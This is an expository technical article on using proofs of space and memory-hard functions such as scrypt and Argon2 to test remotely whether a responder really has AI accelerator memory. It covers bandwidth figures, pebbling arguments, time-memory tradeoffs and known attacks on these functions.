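# Proofs of space, memory-hard functions and proofs of spacetime as tests of accelerator memory

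## What a memory test would have to prove

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. The best-known example is the H100, from the American chip company NVIDIA. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM built in layers, sit beside the processor and are wired to it through a very wide connection. This memory matters as much as the arithmetic, according to the industry analysis *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), because the chip reads the model's weights out of HBM again for every token of text that a language model produces. Memory speed therefore limits how fast most of this work runs.

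Someone who rents accelerators in a distant data centre, or must count them under an agreement, usually cannot inspect the server physically. They can only send it a problem and time the answer. This party is the *verifier*. The *responder* is the party that answers and claims to have a certain accelerator. It controls its machine completely, can run any program, and may answer with a *substitute*, meaning any hardware other than the accelerator it claims to have.

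Cryptographers already have tools that force a computer to use memory or storage. Memory-hard functions such as scrypt make password guessing expensive, and proofs of space such as the one in the cryptocurrency Chia show that somebody has set disk space aside. Nobody designed these tools to identify an accelerator. According to *Sustained Space Complexity* (2017), memory-hard functions are meant to be egalitarian, so computing one should cost about as much on special hardware as on an ordinary processor. But a verifier who wants to tell an H100 from a cheap server needs a task on which the two differ as much as possible.

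### Four claims in one sentence

"This accelerator has 80 GB of HBM" bundles together four claims, and a test can support one of them while leaving the others open.

The weakest claim is *capacity*, meaning that the responder can hold 80 GB of data somewhere, which any large server can do. NVIDIA says its newest server processor, Vera, takes up to 1.5 TB of ordinary DRAM, enough to hold the memory contents of eighteen H100s.

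*Bandwidth* is the claim that the responder can read those 80 GB at the speed of HBM, which is 3.35 TB/s for an H100. This rules out much hardware, but it does not single out one chip, because bandwidth adds up across devices. Two processors with graphics-card memory, each holding half of the data and reading at 2 TB/s, would together read faster than the H100.

A memory test would also have to prove that the memory sits beside the chip that computes the answer, which is hard to tell from software. On NVIDIA's Grace–Blackwell machines, programs use a single address space, and the same pointer may lead to HBM or to *host memory*, the ordinary DRAM attached to the server's main processor. In *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) ran the same simple array calculation on both and measured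 3,963 GB/s from HBM and 304 GB/s from host memory. When they let a program's data grow to 125% of the GPU memory, the program still ran, but its rate fell from more than 4,600 GB/s to about 970 GB/s. A responder that overstates its memory by a quarter can therefore still produce the right answer, and only timing the response would reveal the overstatement.

The speed of memory can indicate its location because of how the memory is wired to the processor. Each HBM stack needs over a thousand wires to the neighbouring processor, as Patel and colleagues describe. A circuit board cannot carry wires that dense, so the stacks have to sit in the same package as the processor, right at the processor's edge. It is hard to deliver terabytes per second to a single chip from memory that is farther away.

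The last claim is *exclusivity*, meaning that no other chip the responder claims to own is using the same memory at the same moment. Existing hardware features make this easier to fake. NVIDIA lets an operator split one H100 into as many as seven partitions of 10 GB each, and *The MALL is Open* (Tee, 2025), a thesis on AMD's accelerators, describes how one MI300X can appear as eight separate GPUs. A larger chip can also pass for several smaller ones. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has enough memory to imitate three H100s at once, with nearly twice the bandwidth needed for each. If the verifier sends its challenges one after another, a single chip can answer for many that don't exist, so the challenges have to arrive at the same time.

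### How fast the different memories are

Three numbers describe a memory for this purpose. Capacity is how many bytes it holds, bandwidth how many it delivers per second, and latency how long a single read takes. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the *full-read time*, the least time in which the memory can deliver its whole contents once:

full-read time = capacity ÷ bandwidth

For the H100 that is 80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s, or about 24 milliseconds.

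The HBM figures below come from NVIDIA's specifications for the H100, the H200 and the Rubin GPU, which was in full production in late 2026. The figures for Groq 3, a chip that keeps its data in on-chip SRAM, and the bandwidth of the Vera processor come from Hashrate Index, a hardware and mining site. The figures for Rubin CPX, an accelerator announced with graphics-card memory (GDDR7), come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put the cost of GDDR7 per gigabyte at less than half that of HBM. The H100 latencies are measurements from *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* (Manjunath and Ramachandra M, 2026). The latencies for server DRAM and flash are rules of thumb, and the flash bandwidth is the maximum for the four PCIe lanes that a fast drive normally has.

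| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Latency | Full-read time | Time to read 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM (H100 L2 cache) | about 50 MB | – | 145 ns | – | does not fit |
| On-chip SRAM (Groq 3) | about 500 MB | about 80 TB/s | – | 6 µs | needs 160 chips |
| HBM3 (H100) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 353 ns | 24 ms | 24 ms |
| HBM3E (H200) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | – | 29 ms | 17 ms |
| HBM4 (Rubin) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | – | 15 ms | 4 ms |
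| GDDR7 (Rubin CPX) | 128 GB | about 2 TB/s | – | 64 ms | 40 ms |
| Server DRAM (Vera) | 1.5 TB | 1.2 TB/s | about 100 ns | 1.25 s | 67 ms |
| Flash (one 4 TB drive) | 4 TB | at most 16 GB/s | tens of µs or more | about 4 min | 5 s |

Server DRAM looks faster here than its reputation because 67 ms is how long the server's own processor would take to read the data. An accelerator has to fetch the same data over a link, and advertised link speeds need halving because they combine both directions, while a fetch gets only the one-way rate. NVIDIA gives 900 GB/s for the connection between its Grace processor and Hopper GPU, whereas *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) gives 450 GB/s in each direction. The 128 GB/s that NVIDIA lists for PCIe 5.0, the standard slot in a server, is likewise 64 GB/s each way.

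| Link | One-way speed | Time to move 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes (H100, H200) | 64 GB/s | 1.25 s |
| NVLink between GPUs (H100, H200) | 450 GB/s | 0.18 s |
| NVLink between GPUs (Rubin) | 1.5 TB/s | 53 ms |

An H100 takes about fifty times as long to read 80 GB from host memory over PCIe as from its own HBM. This gap is the most promising basis for a memory test. Reading the data from graphics-card memory would take only 1.7 times as long as from HBM.

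Latency separates the candidates much less well. Experimenters usually measure it by pointer chasing. They fill an array so that each entry holds the position of the next one to read, in random order, and the chip cannot start a read until the previous one has finished. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports 571 clock cycles for a gaming card, the RTX 4090, against 566 for the A100 and 656 for the H800, a sibling of the H100. A test made of dependent reads would therefore give HBM no advantage. It would also take 220 seconds at the H100's latency to follow a chain through 80 GB in steps of 128 bytes, which requires 625 million reads. To read the same 80 GB in 24 milliseconds, the H100 must keep more than a megabyte of requests in flight at any moment, so a bandwidth test has to consist of many independent reads.

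### Setting the deadline

A deadline is useless if honest hardware misses it, and published specifications are an unreliable basis for setting one. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian news report of November 2026, NVIDIA lowered the stated memory bandwidth of the Rubin GPU from 22 to 19.2 TB/s. This raised the calculated time for a full memory read from 13 to 15 ms, so a verifier who had set a 14 ms limit from the old figure would have failed every honest Rubin. The same report's totals for an eight-GPU server work out to roughly 250 GB of memory and 16 TB/s of bandwidth per GPU, so the name "Rubin" alone does not determine either figure.

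Real programs also fall short of the specified bandwidth. Manjunath and Ramachandra M found that streaming reads on the H100 reach 91 to 94% of it, so reading the full 80 GB takes 25 or 26 ms. Small changes to the code can make this much slower. In their tests, bandwidth fell from about 3,050 to 1,980 GB/s when each thread issued eight reads at a time instead of two, for reasons they could not determine. An H100 running the slower code would need 40 ms to read its memory, the same time the table gives for GDDR7. Unless the verifier supplies well-tuned code or demands the speed that only such code reaches, it cannot tell slow software on the right chip from fast software on the wrong one.

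The network also adds delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a verifier 1,000 km away waits at least 10 ms for the round trip, and congestion makes the wait irregular. Repeated passes through the memory make the timing difference much larger than this noise. A hundred passes take 2.4 seconds from HBM and 125 seconds over PCIe, so a few milliseconds of network noise don't obscure the result. Repetition doesn't change the 1.7 to 1 ratio against graphics memory, but it makes that difference easier to detect too.

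The time a device takes to read all its memory barely changes when a chip is split into slices. For a 96 GB version of the H100, *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* lists 94.5 GiB of usable memory at 3,175 GiB/s for the whole chip, and 11 GiB at 406 GiB/s for the smallest slice. A full read therefore takes about 30 ms on the whole chip and 27 ms on the slice. A verifier who asks each device to read all its memory and checks only the time could count one accelerator as seven, so the challenge must also fix the number of bytes to be read.

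### Making the reading unavoidable

The timing is meaningless if the responder can answer without reading the data from memory. Suppose the verifier sends 80 GB of data and asks for the sum of all the bytes. The responder can compute the sum once, keep it, and discard the data. If a quick formula generates the data from a short random seed, the responder can keep only the seed and recompute whatever it needs. The test therefore needs contents that nobody can compress or regenerate with little computation, and the standard way to make them is hashing.

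A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, 32 bytes in the common SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one letter gives an output that looks unrelated. Proofs in this field usually make the *random oracle assumption*, which treats the hash function as a black box that returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string when an input is repeated. Under this assumption, nobody can learn an output without querying the box on that exact input, and nobody can store a thousand outputs in the space of five hundred. Real hash functions are public formulas, so the assumption is false for them. *Sustained Space Complexity* argues that it is unavoidable because complexity theory could not prove even much simpler lower bounds without an assumption of this kind.

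A *labelled graph* chains such hashes together. In a small example, the nodes are numbered 1 to 8 and an arrow runs from each node to the next. Three longer arrows run from 3 to 6, from 2 to 7 and from 1 to 8. A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows leading into it. Each node's label is the hash of its number and its parents' labels, so label 6 is H(6, label 5, label 3). The verifier asks for label 8 and sends a fresh seed that enters every hash, so the responder can't prepare the labels in advance.

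*Pebbling* models the memory this takes as a game. A pebble on a node means that the node's label is in memory. The player may put a pebble on a node only if all its parents had pebbles at the end of the previous step, and may remove pebbles at any time. Each placement takes one hash. Labels 1, 2 and 3 in this graph are all used again near the end, so a player needs four pebbles to avoid computing any label twice. The table compares this game with one that uses half the memory.

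| Step | Four pebbles: label computed | In memory afterwards | Two pebbles: label computed | In memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 5 | 3, 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1, 2, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 1, 7 | 1 again | 1, 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 again | 2, 6 |
| 9 | | | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | | | 1 again | 1, 7 |
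| 11 | | | 8 | 8 |

Using half the memory requires three extra hashes. This is a *time-memory tradeoff*. Every construction of this kind has one, and its steepness matters. If the same pattern is extended to 2,000 nodes, a player with full memory needs 1,000 pebbles and 2,000 steps, while a player with two pebbles needs about 500,000 steps. But a moderate cheat can keep every second label of the first thousand, leaving each missing label one hash away from a stored one. This saves almost half the memory for about 25% more hashing, which may barely slow a fast chip.

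*Depth-robustness* prevents this kind of thinning out. A graph is (*e*, *d*)-depth-robust if removing any *e* nodes always leaves a path of at least *d* nodes. The removed nodes represent the labels that the cheat kept. The surviving path is a row of missing labels, each of which depends on the one before it, so a thousand processors can compute them no faster than one. In a plain chain of eight nodes, keeping labels 3 and 6 leaves no gap longer than two. In the graph above, the same choice leaves the path 1, 2, 7, 8, because there is an arrow from 2 to 7. The cheat's best choice is to keep 3 and 7, which still leaves the path 4, 5, 6, so the graph is (2, 3)-depth-robust.

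Large graphs can do far better. *Sustained Space Complexity* constructs graphs of *n* nodes in which *e* + *d* can come arbitrarily close to *n*. An 80 GB memory holds 2.5 billion labels of 32 bytes. If *e* + *d* reaches 90% of that number and a cheating responder keeps half of the labels, there is still a path of a billion missing labels. At an assumed 50 nanoseconds per hash, computing them in order takes 50 seconds, while an honest responder just looks up the answer.

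The theory has two drawbacks. The number of parents per node grows with the logarithm of *n*, and the honest responder must also compute its labels one after another, which takes about two minutes at the same speed. An accelerator is fast only when it performs thousands of operations at once. Splitting the memory into thousands of small graphs speeds up the filling, but it shortens the cheat's penalty path by the same factor.

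The proofs are also weaker when the responder starts with an empty memory and only has to deliver the last label. With two parents per node, the paper proves that any strategy needs memory on the order of *n*/log *n* for on the order of *n* steps, and the guarantee for such graphs cannot be made much stronger. For 2.5 billion labels, the logarithm is about 31. Ignoring constants, which the theorem does not state, the test therefore certifies 2.6 GB out of 80 GB.

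### From a deadline to a kind of memory

Even with a perfect graph, a memory test establishes only that someone produced a correct answer by a certain time. Under the random oracle assumption and a pebbling bound, the verifier can conclude from the answer that the responder either held the labels or did a known amount of extra hashing. The deadline can rule out the extra hashing if the verifier knows how fast the best hashing hardware is. To conclude that the labels were in HBM, the verifier also needs a survey of what else could have delivered them in time. No theorem covers that step, and the survey goes out of date. A reply within 26 ms would have been good evidence of H100-class memory when little else could read 80 GB that fast, but a Rubin GPU does it in 4 ms.

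A responder that can finish 20 ms before the deadline could also use that time to forward the challenge to another site, since 20 ms is enough for a round trip over fibre to a machine 2,000 km away. The verifier would receive a correct reply on time from the address where the H100 is supposed to be, even if the only hardware there were a network card relaying the messages.

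## scrypt: a hash function that needs memory

Websites usually store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who steals the hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and compare the results. The traditional defence was to repeat the hash thousands of times, so that each guess took longer. *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* (Percival, 2009) pointed out that this defence weakens as chips improve. The circuit that computes the hash keeps shrinking, so an attacker can fit more copies on the same silicon and test more guesses for the same money. The paper proposed scrypt, a hash function that occupies a lot of memory while it runs. An ordinary computer already has the memory, but an attacker who builds custom chips must buy it for every copy of the circuit.

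Percival's estimates for chips of about 2002 imply that one circuit for Salsa20/8, the small hash inside scrypt, takes up 0.12 mm². The gibibyte of DRAM that scrypt needs at the larger of two settings takes up about 860 mm², or seven thousand times as much. Percival also estimated that hardware to find a password of eight random characters in a year would cost $920,000 for PBKDF2, an older function that only repeats a hash, and $19 billion for scrypt, although computing either function took four or five seconds on a laptop. Percival warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which is much smaller than the 20,000-fold difference between the two costs.

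### Filling and reading

The core of scrypt is a procedure called ROMix. It starts from a block of data B and a number N:

1. Store B as V₀, hash it to get V₁, hash that to get V₂, and so on up to V₍N−1₎. Hash once more and call the result X.
2. Read the end of X as a number, divide it by N and take the remainder *j*. Fetch V*ⱼ*, combine it with X bit by bit (the XOR operation), and hash the combination to get a new X.
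3. Repeat step 2 until it has run N times, then output X.

If N = 8 and X ends in the number 29, the next value read is V₅, because 29 divided by 8 leaves a remainder of 5. The position after that depends on the new X, so nobody can know it before the hash that produces the new X is finished. Drawn as a labelled graph, the filling stage is a plain chain, and a cheat could easily store only some of its labels and recompute the rest. The reading stage gives each new node a second parent, and the previous node's hash determines which one.

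The blocks are larger than ordinary hash outputs. Percival worried that memory latency would come to dominate the running time, and therefore built a hash that works on 128·*r* bytes at once, where *r* is adjustable. This gives

memory = 128 · N · *r* bytes.

*The scrypt Password-Based Key Derivation Function* (Percival and Josefsson, 2016), the public specification, suggests *r* = 8, which makes each block 1 KiB. It also requires N to be a power of two, so with *r* = 8 standard scrypt can fill 69 GB or 137 GB but nothing in between. The original ROMix works with any N. A third parameter, *p*, sets the number of independent copies of ROMix. These can run one after another in the same memory, so a larger *p* adds work without requiring more memory.

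### Keeping every *k*-th block

A responder can save memory by keeping only V₀, V*ₖ*, V₂*ₖ* and so on. To get a missing block, it hashes forward from the nearest earlier block it stored. With *k* = 4, it gets V₆ by hashing V₄ twice. The distance is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *k* − 1, so each read takes (*k* − 1)/2 extra hashes on average. An honest run takes 2N hashes, N while filling the memory and N while reading from it.

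| Blocks kept | Memory for an 80 GB instance | Average extra hashes per read | Total hashing (honest run = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 GB | 0 | 1 |
| Every 2nd | 40 GB | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Every 4th | 20 GB | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Every 8th | 10 GB | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Every 100th | 0.8 GB | 49.5 | 25.75 |

The first memory savings require little extra computation. A responder whose processor hashes 25% faster than the verifier expects can leave out half of the memory and still finish on time. But extra processors don't help with a single instance, because each hash depends on the result of the one before.

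The cryptocurrency Litecoin used this tradeoff commercially. Its miners hash slightly different inputs until one result falls below a target, and everyone else on the network recomputes the winning hash to check it. Litecoin reduced scrypt's memory to keep this check fast, according to the survey *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019). A message on a mailing list of the security project Openwall (2013) gives the settings as N = 1024, *r* = 1 and *p* = 1. These settings use 128 KiB of memory, compared with 16 MiB for the smaller setting in Percival's cost estimates.

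Supporters of scrypt mining claimed that it would stay profitable only on ordinary processors, but the Bitcoin Wiki's *Scrypt proof of work* says it "completely failed" in this goal. At 128 KiB, scrypt ran about ten times as fast on GPUs as on CPUs, according to a presentation by Openwall, which noted that a graphics card's memory has more bandwidth than a CPU's L2 cache. GPU miners also left out blocks. The documentation of the mining program cgminer calls *k* the "lookup gap" and reports that performance peaks at a gap of 2, so these GPUs mined fastest when they stored only half of the blocks. Custom chips followed later; in October 2013 CoinDesk's *Scrypt-based miners and the new cryptocurrency arms race* reported that several companies planned dedicated scrypt hardware, and the 2019 survey describes such machines as hundreds of times more efficient.

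Part of the problem is that a Litecoin-sized instance takes only 128 KiB, which fits on a chip. An H100's L2 cache could hold about 380 of them, and they would then hardly need HBM.

### What the theorem guarantees

Percival's paper included a proof that ROMix is memory-hard. In 2017, *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard*, by Alwen, Chen and colleagues, showed that this proof was wrong because it did not properly account for what an attacker might already have stored about the hash function. The 2017 paper then proved a stronger result using a different method.

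Their result concerns *cumulative memory complexity*. The cumulative memory of one run is the number of bits in memory at each step, added up over all steps. The complexity of a function is the smallest such sum that any algorithm computing it can achieve. Cryptographers prefer this sum to peak memory because a password cracker works on many guesses at once. If each guess needs a lot of memory only briefly, the cracker can stagger the guesses so that they share the same memory.

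For *n* blocks of *w* bits, the theorem states that any algorithm that computes scrypt has, except with tiny probability, a cumulative memory of more than

*n*² · (*w* − 4 log *n*) / 25.

The proof treats the block hash as a random oracle and lets the attacker make any number of hash calls in parallel at each step. "Maximally" refers to the growth with *n*². The sum can't grow faster for any function that an honest user can compute in about *n* steps, since such a user fills at most *n* blocks and holds them for about *n* steps. This result depends on the positions being unpredictable. Alwen and Serbinenko had shown earlier that an algorithm that knew all the positions in advance could reduce the sum to the order of *n*^1.5 · *w*, by discarding each block and recomputing it shortly before its next use.

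An honest run has a cumulative memory of about 1.5 *n*² blocks, because the memory is half full on average while it fills and full while the responder reads. Keeping only every second block lowers this to *n*², and keeping only every eighth lowers it to 0.625 *n*². Keeping even fewer blocks brings it closer to 0.5 *n*² but never below. These cheats therefore reduce cumulative memory by at most two thirds, however little memory they use at any one time.

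The weakness of this guarantee for a memory test is that a sum of memory over time doesn't distinguish 80 GB held for a minute from 0.8 GB held for a hundred minutes. Blocki and Holman (2025) note in *Data-Dependent Memory-Hard Functions* that scrypt can run in any amount of space *s*, from two blocks upwards, if it may take on the order of N²/*s* steps. With scrypt, only a deadline can stop the responder from using less memory for longer. A stronger property called sustained space addresses this by requiring high memory use over many steps.

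Even with a deadline, the proven amount of memory is modest. Suppose the responder has to fill 80 GB and has only enough time for the 2*n* steps of an honest run. Dividing the bound by 2*n* gives an average of *nw*/50, so the theorem guarantees an average of 1.6 GB. If the responder can hash twice as fast as the verifier assumed, it has time for twice as many steps, and the guaranteed average drops to 0.8 GB. These figures are probably low largely because the proof is loose, since the best strategy Alwen and colleagues describe has a sum about twelve times as high as their bound. They suggest ways to narrow the gap to a factor of 1.44, which would raise the 1.6 GB to about 14 GB.

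One step of their proof suggests a simpler test. The responder fills its memory, and the verifier then asks for one random block. If the responder has kept only enough data for *p* blocks, at least half of the blocks will take it more than about *n*/(2*p*) hashes to produce, even if it stored mixtures of blocks instead of whole ones. A responder that kept 1% of the memory therefore needs at least 50 hashes for half of the blocks. On Percival's laptop, scrypt hashed a 1 KiB block in about 1.8 microseconds, so 50 hashes take 90 microseconds, which is too short a delay to detect over a long-distance network. ROMix solves this by making the responder's machine do millions of such lookups in a row.

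### One instance on an H100

Suppose a verifier asks an H100 to run a single instance of ROMix over its whole 80 GB in blocks of 1 KiB. That makes 78 million blocks and as many reads, and each read has to wait for the last. Manjunath and Ramachandra M measured about 353 nanoseconds for one dependent read from HBM. If the whole block arrives after one such delay and hashing takes no time at all, the data rate is

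1,024 bytes ÷ 353 ns = 2.9 GB/s.

This is 0.09% of the 3,350 GB/s that the memory can deliver. The reading stage takes 28 seconds, while the H100 could read the same amount of data in 24 milliseconds. Hashing lowers the rate further. At the speed of Percival's laptop, the rate would fall to about 0.5 GB/s and the whole run would take five minutes.

A cheap server is better suited to this task. A single read from its DRAM takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, so it would finish the reading stage in about 8 seconds, excluding the time spent hashing. Passing the test would prove at most that the responder has 80 GB of some kind of memory, and the H100 would be among the slower devices that could pass.

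Larger blocks would fetch more data per read, but they would also take proportionally longer to hash, because scrypt hashes a block in 64-byte pieces and each piece has to wait for the result of the previous one. To have enough data in flight for the full bandwidth, a single instance would need blocks of about 1.2 MB (3,350 GB/s × 353 ns), or *r* of about 9,200. With blocks that large, the processor would spend nearly all its time hashing while the memory sat idle.

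### Many instances at once

Running many instances in parallel does use the bandwidth. If hashing took no time, about 1,150 instances would keep 1.2 MB in flight. At the laptop's hashing speed, each instance would have a read under way only a sixth of the time, so the H100 would need about 7,000 instances.

But the instances have to share the 80 GB, so each gets 69 MB if there are 1,150 of them and 11 MB if there are 7,000. The theorem applies to each instance separately, and the computation doesn't require them to run at the same time or in the same place. A responder with little memory can run them one after another, and one with eight small graphics cards can run an eighth of them on each card. Only the deadline can force a responder to use all 80 GB at once in one place, and it does so only if no cheaper collection of hardware can finish the instances in time.

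Leaving out blocks is also more attractive in this setting. The responder makes one read whether it fetches the block it needs or the stored block just before it. If memory bandwidth limits the speed, the processor has time for the extra hash, and a device with 40 GB can match an honest one with 80 GB. The verifier could choose a heavier hash so that the extra work shows up in the timing, but then the test would measure arithmetic instead of memory. scrypt may already have that problem on a GPU. Hashing data at the full speed of an H100's memory would take more than 20 trillion simple integer operations per second, going by the operation count in the specification. Functions such as Ethash are meant to make memory bandwidth the limit.

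### Checking the answer

To check the result, the verifier has to repeat the whole run, using either the same amount of memory or much more time. *Egalitarian computing* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2016) explains that functions of this type carry out a long chain of computation without solving a puzzle whose solution is easy to check, and that looking at a few blocks, such as the last ones, doesn't help.

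The verifier can at least do this in advance, without a deadline, on an ordinary server. But each accelerator needs its own seed, since otherwise one machine could compute the answer for all of them. Each answer can also be used for only one test. At five minutes per 80 GB instance, preparing one round of challenges for 10,000 accelerators would take one processor core about 35 days.

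## Argon2 and the attacks that compute it with less memory

In 2015, Argon2 won the Password Hashing Competition, a public contest for a successor to functions like scrypt. Biryukov, Dinu and Khovratovich (2015), in *Argon2*, criticised scrypt for a time-memory tradeoff that lets an attacker save memory with little extra computation, and for tying running time to memory size. Argon2 lets the user set running time and memory size separately.

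Unlike scrypt, which fills its memory before it starts reading at random, Argon2 does both at the same time. It computes each new block from the block just before it and one earlier block from somewhere else in memory:

B[*j*] = G(B[*j* − 1], B[φ(*j*)]).

Each block is 1 KiB. The function G XORs the two input blocks, arranges the result as an 8 × 8 grid of 16-byte pieces, and scrambles every row and then every column with a routine from the hash function BLAKE2b. Every byte of the output therefore depends on every byte of both inputs. If G worked through its input from front to back, a cheat could start on the first piece of a block before finishing the missing parent, and recomputation would add almost no time.

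*Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications* (Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, 2021), published as RFC 9106, is the current specification. It allows almost any memory size up to 4 TiB, so a verifier can ask for 80 GB directly. The user can also divide the memory into as many as 16 million *lanes*, which different processor cores fill in parallel. Each lane has four segments, and all lanes must finish a segment before any lane starts the next. A new block can draw its second parent from its own lane or from finished segments of any other lane. Each *pass* through memory after the first replaces every block with the XOR of the old block and a new one. The result is a hash of the XOR of all lanes' last blocks.

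The three variants differ in how they choose φ(*j*), the address of the second parent. Argon2d takes it from the first bytes of the previous block, so the address is unknown until that block is finished. Argon2i computes its addresses from public numbers such as the pass, the lane and the memory size, so an attacker who can observe which addresses a program reads learns nothing about the password. Argon2id, now the main variant, behaves like Argon2i for the first half of the first pass and like Argon2d afterwards. Argon2d is the natural choice for a verifier, because a memory test has no password to protect and fixed addresses would let a cheating responder reuse one memory-saving plan for every challenge.

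### The price of missing blocks

To recompute a missing block, a cheat needs both of its parents. If those are missing too, the cheat needs their parents, and the work can double at each level. Biryukov, Dinu and Khovratovich estimated this work with a *ranking* attack, which stores blocks at regular intervals along with the blocks that would be hardest to recompute. The first three columns below give their figures for one pass. The last column gives the total hashing for scrypt when a cheat keeps the same share of its blocks.

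| Memory kept | Computation (honest run = 1) | Time with unlimited processors | scrypt: computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 1.75 |
| 1/5 | 344 | 10.3 | 2 |
| 1/6 | 4,660 | 17 | 2.25 |
| 1/7 | 262,144 | 27 | 2.5 |

The table has no figure for an eighth of the memory, but the computation is already infeasible at a seventh. The protection is weakest at half the memory, which requires only 50% more work. These penalties are for one particular attack and don't prove that no better one exists. Somebody soon found a better attack on Argon2i.

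### The Alwen–Blocki attack

*Efficiently Computing Data-Independent Memory-Hard Functions* (Alwen and Blocki, 2016) describes an attack on functions whose memory addresses are known in advance. The attacker first finds a small set of blocks that, if stored, leaves only short chains of dependencies among the missing blocks. In graph terms, removing these few nodes makes the graph shallow.

One pass of Argon2i with a single lane and a million blocks fills about 1 GB. An attacker can divide the sequence into 100 layers of 10,000 blocks and store only about 14% of the blocks. These are the blocks whose second parent lies in their own layer, about 13% of the total because Argon2 favours recent blocks, plus every hundredth block. Within a layer, the missing blocks then depend on each other only in runs of at most 99, and all other links lead back to earlier layers. The longest chain of missing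 blocks is therefore at most 100 × 99 = 9,900 steps, down from a million.

The attack then alternates between two phases:

1. In a *light phase*, the attacker computes the next 100,000 blocks in the normal order. It holds the stored set and the second parents it will need, at most 24% of the full memory, and throws everything else away.
2. Before the next light phase, it needs second parents that it has discarded. It recomputes all the missing blocks from the stored set, one layer at a time, with about a hundred cores working on separate stretches of each layer. This takes at most 9,900 steps. It then keeps the blocks it needs for the next phase and discards the rest.

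Recomputation can need nearly the full memory, but only for about a tenth of the time. An attacker testing many passwords can therefore stagger the runs so that they don't all need that much memory at once. In this example, a run uses at most 34% of the full memory on average, compared with 50% for an honest run.

The saving grows with the size of the memory. For an honest run of *n* blocks, chip area multiplied by time is of order *n*². Alwen and Blocki reduced this product to order *n*^1.75 · log *n* for Argon2i, and proved that it can be brought below order *n*² for any function with fixed addresses. Blocki and Zhou, in *On the Depth-Robustness and Cumulative Pebbling Cost of Argon2i*, later found a better attack on Argon2i and a lower bound that nearly matches it. According to RFC 9106, the attack's advantage grows as *n*^0.233, and no attack can do better than *n*^0.25.

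Researchers disputed how much this matters at practical sizes. Khovratovich announced a revised version in *Argon2 v.1.3* and wrote that the attack was not efficient against Argon2i with three or more passes. Alwen (2016) replied in *Memory-Hard Functions* that, by his analysis, Argon2i with 1 GB of memory needed at least six passes, plus one more for each quadrupling of memory. He also sketched a device that would carry out the attack on 4,096 instances at once, using one large chip with 4,096 hash cores, 256 smaller chips and about 50 GB of memory. He said the attack was neither "apocalyptic" nor "only theoretical". A few months later, in *Towards Practical Attacks on Argon2i and Balloon Hashing*, Alwen and Blocki (2016) simulated improved versions of the attack with limited parallelism and concluded that Argon2i needed more than ten passes. The proposed standard at the time described six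 passes as a "paranoid" setting.

RFC 9106, by Biryukov and colleagues, accepts part of this criticism. It states that for 1 GiB, the attack lowers the product of chip area and time by a factor of 3 with three passes and 2 with six. The factor rises by about 0.5 with each doubling of memory, so with 80 GB and three passes it would be about 6. Their main answer was to recommend Argon2id, in which most addresses depend on the data. The best attack they know on Argon2id lowers the product by a factor of 2.1 with one pass and 1.33 with more. They still recommend few passes, since a user with a fixed amount of time can use it to fill more memory instead.

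For a test of one accelerator, the Alwen–Blocki attack is less dangerous than these factors suggest. A responder with 40 GB gains little from low average memory use if the recomputation phases still need close to 80 GB. But an operator who claims a hundred accelerators can stagger the hundred instances, as a password cracker does. Argon2d avoids this because the attack works only if the addresses are known beforehand.

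### Counting the steps with a full memory

All the factors above apply to products or sums of memory and time, which are the right measures of the cost of cracking passwords. These measures don't suit a claim about how much memory a device has because, as with scrypt, using less memory for longer can give the same value.

*Sustained space complexity* avoids this problem. The *s*-sustained space complexity of a function is the fewest steps that any algorithm computing it can spend holding at least *s* bits in memory. With a threshold *s* of 60 GB, steps that hold 80 GB count and steps that hold 0.8 GB don't, however many there are. The measure is also stricter than cumulative memory, since a run with *t* steps at or above *s* has a sum of at least *s* · *t*. *Sustained Space Complexity* also gives a hardware reason for preferring it. In a flat circuit, the wiring to reach a memory of size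 M takes up area proportional to M^1.5, so one large memory needs more wiring area than many small ones of the same total size.

Ideally, a function that takes N steps to compute would force everyone to hold on the order of N blocks for on the order of N steps. Blocki and Holman explain that this is impossible, because an old pebbling result always allows a strategy with N/log N blocks. That strategy takes exponential time, so it rules out the guarantee but is not a practical attack. A realistic goal is to force a choice between holding the memory and having much higher cumulative memory use, which is the memory held summed over all steps. Functions with fixed addresses cannot achieve even this for memory proportional to N, because the Alwen–Blocki attack keeps both quantities low.

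Blocki and Holman construct a data-dependent function that does, called DEGSample. It fills memory according to a fixed graph, then answers a chain of challenges. Each challenge requires a random earlier label and is revealed only after the previous one is answered. scrypt has the same two stages, but it fills memory along a plain chain, while DEGSample uses a graph that is robust in two ways. If many nodes are removed, a constant fraction of the rest still lie at the end of a long path. If fewer are removed, a constant fraction of the rest still have ancestors that are hard to recompute.

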